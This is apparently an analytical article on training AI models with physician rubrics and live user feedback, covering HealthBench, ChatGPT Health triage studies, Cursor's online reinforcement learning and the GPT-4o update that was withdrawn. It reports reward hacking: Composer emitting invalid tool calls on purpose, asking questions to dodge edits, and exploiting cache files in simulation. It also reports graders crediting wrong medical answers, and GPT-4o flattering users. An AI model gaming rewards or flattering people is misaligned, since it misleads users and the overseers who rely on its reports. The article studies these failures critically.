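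OpenAI added HealthBench Professional in 2026 for clinicians' own work. It covers consultations about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, physicians wrote the conversations and the rubrics, and other physicians reviewed them in several stages.

### What enters training

OpenAI has explained its testing in much more detail than its training. Its plainest statement about the training came in January 2026, when it announced a set of products for hospitals and wrote that physicians' feedback had "directly informed model training" (OpenAI, 2026). A day earlier, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI had described its physician-led approach as built directly into the model. In July it referred to "dedicated training" for health conversations.

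OpenAI publishes system cards with its models to document their safety tests, but these add little. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists the sources of the training data as public internet pages, material from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. Physicians may be among the human trainers, but OpenAI does not mention them there.

Physicians' feedback therefore enters training, but OpenAI has not disclosed how. It could use the rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, or use the physicians' preferred answers as examples. Researchers could also read the reviews and adjust the training data by hand. These announcements and system cards also do not state how many of the 700,000 reviews OpenAI used for training and how many it used only to measure the result. The June account describes the rubrics as a way to measure answers.

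If the same group of physicians shapes both the training and the test, a rising score shows that the model has learned what this group values. It is weaker evidence that patients get better advice, because any blind spot the physicians share will affect both the training and the test. OpenAI also refers to other, held-out health tests, but they are internal.

Users' conversations are another possible source of training data. In January OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations inside ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health questions. But early users had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. Since July the exclusion has covered any conversation that draws on connected medical records or Apple Health data. For other health conversations, the user's general training setting determines whether OpenAI can train on them.

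### Rubrics as rewards

Outside researchers have shown that HealthBench can be used directly for training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, with a larger Qwen model as the main grader, and kept the other 1,000 for testing. *RubricsTree* trained on conversations from the consensus subset, because criteria that physicians agree on give a steadier reward.

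When a grader's verdicts are used as rewards, the model can learn the grader's mistakes. This is a particular worry in health, because training on wrong medical advice can also change a model's behaviour in other areas. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a team at the data company Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts with rubrics, in two runs that differed only in the grader. One run used GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of the criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%.

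Every 25 training steps, the team calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65%, and the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger grader reached 0.316 at the end of training.

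Across medicine and a parallel set of science questions, 36% of the cases of false credit involved an answer that met only some of a criterion's requirements. For example, an answer might tell a patient to stop a medicine but not to call the doctor. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer did not state. In the rest, it accepted an answer that was on roughly the right subject but did not make the required point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other grader, though the proportions of each type were similar.

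The team also found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They collected the model's answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training.

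A stronger grader did not make up for an incomplete rubric. Frontier models rated the model trained with the stronger grader above the original when they judged by the rubric, but below it when they judged without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the criteria in these rubrics had positive weights, so adding material could raise the model's score, and adding errors did not directly lower it. HealthBench's negative criteria should help, but only against errors that a physician thought to list.

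### Credit for long answers

A long answer has more chances to meet a criterion than a short one, so OpenAI now adjusts its scores for length. It subtracts points for answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points for shorter ones, at a rate of 2.99 points per 500 characters on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI estimated these rates by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity and measuring how much the score rose with length.

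GPT-5.1 has the highest uncorrected HealthBench score in the comparison below, but its answers average 4,222 characters, which is 2,222 over the limit. The correction subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters over the limit, so GPT-5.1 loses 13.3 points and has the lowest corrected score.

| Model | HealthBench, uncorrected | Average length in characters | HealthBench, corrected | HealthBench Professional, corrected |
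|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 60.5 |

The correction is a rough one. It removes the average benefit of length but cannot tell a useful warning about side effects from padding.

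From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the corrected HealthBench score hardly changed, while the HealthBench Professional score rose by 14 points. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for frontier models, and reports that gains on HealthBench Professional predict gains on its internal tests much better than gains on HealthBench do. OpenAI may well be right, but the scores could also follow this pattern if its training had come to concentrate on the kind of work in HealthBench Professional, and outsiders can't rule that out. Simple mistakes also affect the scores. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

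### OpenAI's results in June 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users of ChatGPT, wrote better answers about health than physicians did. Physicians answered representative health conversations. They had unlimited time and could use the internet but not AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared their answers with those of GPT-5.5 Instant and older models, reviewing 3,500 answers in all.

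The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and the older models on accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helping with health decisions. It also found that the model was less likely to miss a warning sign, fail to ask for needed information or ignore the local healthcare system.

This is better evidence than a rubric score, because physicians judged the answers themselves. But OpenAI did not say how many physicians were on the panel, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which answers came from a model. The task also suits a language model, because a physician writing a single reply to a fixed conversation cannot examine the patient or get answers to further questions, as they could in a clinic.

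The Decoder reports that physicians could still improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians on HealthBench without such edits. Newer models may therefore have little left to learn from physicians' own answers, at least by HealthBench's standard, but physicians can still find faults in what the models write.

OpenAI's other main result comes from ordinary use of ChatGPT, where automated monitors look for possible factual errors in health conversations. These conversations amount to billions of messages a week. Over two months, the share of answers with at least one flagged problem fell by 71%. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after. It also did not publish the accuracy of the monitors, which may miss errors that sound plausible. Shorter answers probably don't explain the fall, since GPT-5.5 Instant wrote longer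 answers than its predecessor on all the HealthBench tests.

The results in the system cards are less favourable. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a corrected score of 38.4, compared with 32.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. But GPT-5.1 Instant had already scored 37.6, so most of the gain reversed an earlier drop. In June OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant as similar to its latest frontier models on a combination of health tests that included HealthBench Professional. On that test alone, GPT-5.5 scored 51.8, over 13 points more than GPT-5.5 Instant. Either GPT-5.5 Instant compared better on the other tests, or OpenAI had improved it since May.

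GPT-5.5 Instant also differed from its predecessor in ways not obviously related to health. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult safety prompts, the share of acceptable answers fell from 87% to 70% for gore and from 86% to 81% for sexual content. Nothing suggests that the health training caused these declines, but so much changed between versions that the 71% fall can't simply be credited to the physicians either. In August, GPT-5.6 models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

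### An independent test of ChatGPT Health

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published a much less favourable result in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls their study the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

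The team wrote 60 short cases, ranging from minor complaints to emergencies. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each case was. The team presented each case to ChatGPT Health under 16 conditions, which varied details such as the patient's race or gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance. This gave 960 answers. In each, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

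ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than was needed. It did well on textbook cases such as stroke and worse where the danger was less obvious. In one asthma case, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. Its alerts about a suicide crisis line appeared more reliably for people at lower risk than for those who described how they would harm themselves.

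The 52% comes from only 64 answers, 33 of them wrong, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) showed from the released data in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Those answers were to the only four vignettes where the emergency department was the sole correct answer. Two described an asthma attack, and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. ChatGPT Health got 28 of the 32 asthma answers wrong and 5 of the 32 on ketoacidosis. The figure therefore reflects a serious weakness on one asthma case more than a general failure to recognise emergencies.

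This helps explain how OpenAI's models could score around 95% on HealthBench Consensus, which includes criteria on emergency referral. A model can handle one condition badly and still have a high average over many conversations.

### The dispute over the answer format

The original prompts required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, to choose a letter from A to D, and to answer even if it would normally ask a question first. People rarely use a chatbot this way. In the first version of their paper, in March 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues attributed the triage failures to this format rather than to the models' ability. They withdrew the general claim after running a larger experiment.

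Across their two experiments, they tested three general models from OpenAI (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4), two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two from Google (Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region.

Their first experiment used new cases, including an asthma attack that they gave to five models 25 times in each of two formats. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

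The second experiment used the 60 original vignettes without the 16 variations. A language model also rewrote each vignette as a patient might phrase it, keeping the facts the same, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two language models then sorted the free-text answers into the four levels of urgency.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
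|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free-text answers now made the results worse. Every free-text answer that under-triaged a patient-style emergency was one level too low, and most advised getting care the same day. For the patient with signs of ketoacidosis but no test results, the models recommended checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The graders had to score the main recommendation, so they often counted this as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Across all 60 patient-style vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to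 check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that a rate that varies between 17% and 50% depending on the format is a poor estimate of a chatbot's safety. They also acknowledge that the models wrote new answers in each format, so the models' advice may have changed along with the scoring. Some of the original "errors" were also debatable. The physician who audited a sample of the answers doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go to the emergency department immediately.

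However, the format does not fully explain ChatGPT Health's own errors. On the asthma vignette that gave only symptoms and history, it chose the 24-to-48-hour option under 15 of the 16 conditions. Given the same 16 prompts in the same format, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. ChatGPT Health may use a different model, less reasoning or different instructions, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered without access to the product.

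The conditions that the second experiment left out can matter too. On the ketoacidosis vignette without test results, and with the same answer format throughout, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all 8 versions where nobody played down the symptoms, but in only 1 of the 8 where somebody did. Reassuring relatives are common enough in real life, and a test that uses only the plain vignettes would not reveal this weakness.

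### The missing comparison

On the 60 plain vignettes in the original format, ChatGPT Health got 80.0% right and the six general models averaged 81.8%, so OpenAI's work with physicians gave the product no visible advantage on this test. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that work, because two of the six models are OpenAI's own and may have learned from the same feedback, and Anthropic and Google may have employed medical experts too.

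A product can also improve without any change to the model. Fierce Healthcare reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.4 scored higher on HealthBench Professional inside ChatGPT for Clinicians than on its own. Before the product's launch, physicians tried 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. These results are reassuring about the product as a whole, but the physicians' training feedback is only one possible reason for them.

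Even changing the prompt can improve a model's accuracy. GPT-5.3 Instant got 86.7% of the patient-style vignettes right when it simply chose a letter, and 90.0% when Fraile Navarro and colleagues told it to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient. This was a single run, but the 3.3-point difference is larger than the gap between ChatGPT Health and the average general model.

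The triage dispute shows that feedback from hundreds of physicians did not prevent a consistent error on at least one asthma case, but not whether it made such errors rarer. To find that out, OpenAI would have to train two versions of a model, one without the physicians' feedback, from the same starting point and with otherwise the same data and computation. Physicians who had not helped write the rubrics could then judge both without knowing which was which. The test should also let the models ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model can get the same information if it asks for it.

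## Cursor's coding models, retrained on users' reactions

Programmers who use Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, judge its output as they work, by keeping some of what it writes and discarding the rest, whereas the physicians who review ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI do so as a separate task. Cursor has used these programmers' reactions to retrain two models, Tab and Composer, several times a day. Tab suggests the next edit as the user types, and Composer carries out whole programming tasks.

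SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, according to Hunt (2026) in *Grok Build*. The editor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November but kept the software that runs its coding agents, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Cursor published its accounts of the live training before the name changed.

### When to show a suggestion

Tab runs every time a user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its prediction, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions distract the user, and sometimes no model could predict what the user will do next, so a good model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

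A rival product, GitHub Copilot, handled this in 2022 with a separate filter. The filter used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, to score each situation, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

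Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while showing one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so in the second case the model does better by showing nothing. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

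Training uses a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning:

gradient of average reward = average of [R(s, a) × gradient of log π(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to that action. Each update makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. Cursor doesn't need a separate model of when users accept suggestions, because Tab learns this as part of its own task.

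The average in the formula runs over the actions of the current model, so the data has to be on-policy, meaning that it comes from that model. Suppose Tab makes a certain kind of bad suggestion in 30% of cases, and an update cuts this to 5%. Training on the old data again would penalise the fault six times as often as it now occurs, and could suppress similar good suggestions. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before the next training step. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

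The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer, so by this measure Tab became less distracting but not much more useful. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79, and users would still accept about 30 but reject 49 instead of 70.

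### The five-hour cycle

Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. By March 2026 Cursor was training it in a similar way, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor serves one version of the model (a checkpoint) to users and collects billions of tokens of their interactions with it. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards. Cursor then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the updated model for regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. The whole process takes about five hours.

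The speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Even then, the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a very large batch of interactions to make visible progress. Jackson and colleagues add that stale data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the outcomes. Edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13% less often, and latency (the waiting time) fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not publish the starting rates, the number of users or the length of the test. If the changes are relative and 80% of edits survived with the old version, about 82% survived with the new one, a modest gain that may be worth having across millions of edits. The first two measures closely resemble the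 reactions that Cursor trains on, so they are weak evidence that the code got better.

The regression tests are Cursor's main protection against forgetting. They compare each updated model with the previous one, so they could miss slow drift. At the fastest pace, there are almost five updates a day, or about 144 a month. If each update lowered performance on some untested ability by a tenth of a percentage point, no single comparison would reveal it, but performance would fall by about 14 points in a month. Cursor could guard against this by also comparing each version with one from months earlier, but Jackson and colleagues do not mention doing so.

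### Simulated training comes first

Cursor needs artificial tasks even though it has so much real use to learn from. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, explained why in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. The trainer compares the attempts to tell whether one did well because its solution was good or because the task was easy. A real user makes a request once and gets one answer. Bad answers in the live product also annoy customers, whereas in simulation they only waste computing time. And people won't use a poor model, so it won't get any feedback. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation, then uses live training, which Dzhulgakov called the "cherry on top", to improve a model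 that is already good.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes most of the work. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Cursor continued its pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code, and followed this with a short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then ran reinforcement learning on simulated programming tasks that imitated real Cursor sessions as closely as possible.

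To test whether continued pretraining helped, the team gave three copies of a smaller Qwen coding model different amounts of it, then trained all three with the same SFT and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after SFT also earned more reward after reinforcement learning. This supports domain pretraining more directly than most of the medical studies do, because the versions differed only in how much continued pretraining they received.

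The specialisation helped most on work like Cursor's own. On CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's engineers, Composer 2 scored 61.3 against 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, it scored 61.7 against 47.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi scored 65.1 in Cursor's setup but 73.0 in results reported for Kimi itself.

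All of these results concern programming. Cassano said that Cursor cares only about software engineering inside its own product and wants the model's weights devoted to that alone. Cursor therefore accepts some forgetting, but a model trained this way could also lose behaviour its makers want to keep. The published results don't show whether Composer 2 still declines the harmful requests that Kimi K2.5 declined.

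Composer 2.5 has the same base model and is still the Composer version offered under the new name. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, states that 85% of the model's computation went into Cursor's own training and reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on a harder version of CursorBench, against 52.2% for Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more and harder simulated tasks and to new training methods, and does not mention the live cycle.

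Cursor's newest models are less specialised, and programmers' reactions are only one part of their training. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division and released it on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, with records of how users work with code and tools, but Cursor also added science and office work. The data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench. Grok 4.7 has a larger base model and had a longer run of reinforcement learning. In Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, it scores 46.3% on a newer CursorBench, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 51.8%, but beats that model by 19.6% to 6.7% on a test of legal work.

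### Two reward hacks

Live training gives a model many opportunities for reward hacking because every step between the user's reaction and the final reward can contain a mistake. Jackson and colleagues describe two hacks that Composer learned.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads a file or uses the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so an invalid call could never receive a negative reward. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer began to produce invalid calls on purpose on tasks where it was likely to fail.

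This could happen without any intention on the model's part. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of solving some task. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, something else has to become more likely, and broken calls were the only kind of failure that training never made less likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company noticed the problem.

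The second hack was harder to recognise because it consisted of asking clarifying questions, which are often useful and which Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask instead of editing never reversed, however rarely Composer edited. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor was monitoring that share, noticed the decline and changed the reward function to stabilise it. It has not published the old or the new formula.

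Tab's reward also lets the model avoid a penalty by doing nothing. This works as intended because showing nothing earns 0 and a good suggestion earns more, so making a suggestion has the higher expected reward whenever the user is likely enough to accept it. Composer's reward evidently lacked such a balance. A developer who adds a safe option to a reward has to check what happens when the model always takes it.

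Cursor noticed more obvious habits in simulated training. Composer 2 began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal for everything instead of its other tools. Cursor added rewards to correct such habits as they appeared.

### Whether users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but argue that it is also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code will complain or stop using the product. Developers can then use each attempted hack to find flaws in the reward.

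There is some evidence for this. Cassano reported that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that earn more reward in the simulation. Live training avoids that difference. Simulated training of Composer 2.5 also produced hacks that depended on the artificial setting. In one kind of task, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to write it again. The model once found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another task, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. A real user who had lost code might have been grateful for either solution, but they counted as hacks here because the tasks were meant to train the model to write the code itself.

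But the two live hacks don't support the argument very well. Users could see the broken tool calls and unnecessary questions, and some must have found them irritating, yet the training continued to favour both until Cursor's engineers changed it. The data pipeline discarded the broken tool calls before users' reactions to them could count. Cursor's monitoring caught the second live hack, and monitoring by AI agents also caught the hacks in simulation. The argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves.

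Even an accurate record of users' reactions may not measure whether code is correct. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one commenter on Cursor's post pointed out that people accept some suggestions because they are right and others because editing them would be more work. Training on acceptance would then favour code that is just good enough that users don't bother to correct it.

Tab's reward formula shows how large the problem could be. Suppose a suggestion has a 20% chance of being correct, and users accept every correct suggestion and 10% of the wrong ones. The chance of acceptance is 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80, or 28%. This is above the 25% threshold, so Tab maximises its expected reward by showing a suggestion that is wrong four times out of five.

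Training can then raise the acceptance rate from 28% to 36% in two ways. It can increase the share of correct suggestions from 20% to 29%, or it can leave that share at 20% and make errors harder to see, so that users accept 20% of the wrong suggestions. Both earn the same reward. Cursor's published results don't show that the second has happened, but nobody could detect it from the acceptance rate alone. Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT have a similar weakness, and in experiments with simulated users, models have learned to exploit it.

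Cursor's measure of whether an edit persists in the code is better than acceptance alone, because a programmer may accept an edit and then remove it when a test fails. The size of the improvement depends on how long Cursor waits, which it has not disclosed. In March 2026 Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw or a rare crash may take months to appear. Another commenter on Hacker News suggested tracking whether the code survived review, whether it was still running in production two months later and how many incidents it caused. Such a reward would arrive hundreds of cycles too late to be on-policy, so Cursor could more easily use it to check the model than to train it.

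Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before they return to the user, who will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That feedback will be rarer but clearer, and Cassano expects the training cycle to become longer again because of it. But a finished result may contain thousands of lines that nobody reads closely, and users' acceptance reveals less about the result when they can check less of it. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes verification as becoming the biggest bottleneck in software development with AI.

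Users could also give misleading feedback deliberately. One commenter asked whether a small group of users could keep choosing a malicious software package until the model learned to recommend it. The large batches should make this difficult for common requests, but a rare task might have so few genuine users that a handful of attackers could outnumber them. Cursor does not discuss this in its post.

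### Research on learning from use

Academic researchers have studied learning from deployment on a much smaller scale than Cursor, but they publish more of their measurements. Some look for richer feedback than acceptance or rejection. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again and gave feedback on what was wrong or missing, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were new attempts with feedback.

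They used these messages in two ways. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote an unsatisfactory answer using the user's complaint, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, which also works for requests without follow-up, the model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model chose the best and the worst using a short description of the user's preferences drawn from past conversations. Models trained this way became better at following instructions and adapting to particular users. The second method achieved a length-corrected win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers.

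Neither method learned from live use. WildChat's users were reacting to ChatGPT, but Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, so a user's complaint did not always apply to the answer that the training marked as worse. There were no suitable conversations for mathematics, so the team simulated users who pointed out the wrong step in a solution. Training on this feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users relied on human labels to identify errors, whereas real users would sometimes object to a correct step. The team found it essential to filter out poor feedback from the real conversations.

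*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, from Microsoft Research, describes a way to train a model without rewards. The model plays a simple text game, then uses the records of its games to write notes on what it has learned, such as which moves are illegal. Training then adjusts the model so that, without the notes, it gives each possible next token a probability similar to the one it gives with the notes in its prompt. The improved model then plays again. Cursor used a similar method for Composer 2.5. When the model called a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model to respond the same way without the reminder.

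Over successive rounds, small Qwen models won more often at two games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban. By the third round, one of them needed about 70% as many tokens per turn as at the start. Training a model on its own answers also preserved its ability to follow instructions better than training it on the teacher's answers. But the games' feedback on whether a move had failed was always accurate. A programmer who accepts faulty code gives the model false feedback, and the model would then record the wrong lesson in its notes.

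Cursor has so much data that it can use each interaction for only one update. A smaller company would need to reuse its data, which risks becoming stale. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested data reuse with Qwen3-8B on 100 scenarios in which the model had to follow complex rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. The scenarios arrived in five groups of 20, and the system trained a LoRA adapter while new conversations were still coming in.

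| Method | Success on later, unseen groups | Forgetting of earlier groups | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ (policy gradient) | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation from written feedback | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

Changing the weights worked much better than putting earlier examples in the prompt, which gave no gain. With REINFORCE++, results improved as the system kept each conversation for reuse over more updates, up to 25, but collapsed at 50. Self-distillation still worked at 50. The collapse supports Cursor's insistence on fresh data, but self-distillation's success suggests that the limit depends on the training method. Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind,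 so the results don't show whether the model lost other abilities. The rewards came from an automatic check of the rules, which avoids the problem of users accepting wrong answers.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make the broadest case for continual training in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. They argue that a system should never stop learning if it is too limited to behave perfectly and still receives a reward after its release, because its surroundings will change and a fixed model will gradually fit them less well. One of their main examples is Tab, which keeps encountering new code and libraries. They restrict the argument to trustworthy rewards and count acceptance rates among these, but the example of the barely correct suggestion casts doubt on whether acceptance rates are trustworthy.

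Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi also argue that a fixed model is not necessarily safer than one that keeps learning, even if its developers test it thoroughly before release, because it can become unsafe as the world changes and retraining it by hand carries its own risks. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback version that can take over if the learning model misbehaves. The ride-sharing company Lyft, another of their examples, measured the effect of its new system for matching drivers with riders by alternating it with the old one before launching it globally.

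Cursor's figures do not test its central claim. The 21% and 28% compare a new Tab model with its predecessor, and one round of the same training, with no further updates, might have achieved most of the improvement. To find out, Cursor could keep a small share of its users on one unchanged version and compare it with the continually updated model several months later, measuring whether the code worked as well as whether users accepted it.

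## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the general model then behind ChatGPT. Within days the company had to withdraw the new version because it flattered people. A thumbs-up may only mean that the answer was pleasant. A programmer who accepts a faulty suggestion from Cursor may find out when the code fails, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a business plan is any good has no such test. GPT-4o was not a specialist model, but OpenAI's account is unusually detailed about what can go wrong when a model trains on its users' approval.

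### Five days in April

OpenAI had already released several updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company tests many small changes separately, combines them into a single model and then tests that model. It trains the model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then with reinforcement learning. The reward signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

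The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the new reward from users' ratings had probably increased the sycophancy, because such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Memory also made it worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

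The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, highlighted the model's response to a Reddit user's joke plan to sell excrement on a stick. The model called the idea genius and, according to the user, recommended investing $30,000 in it.

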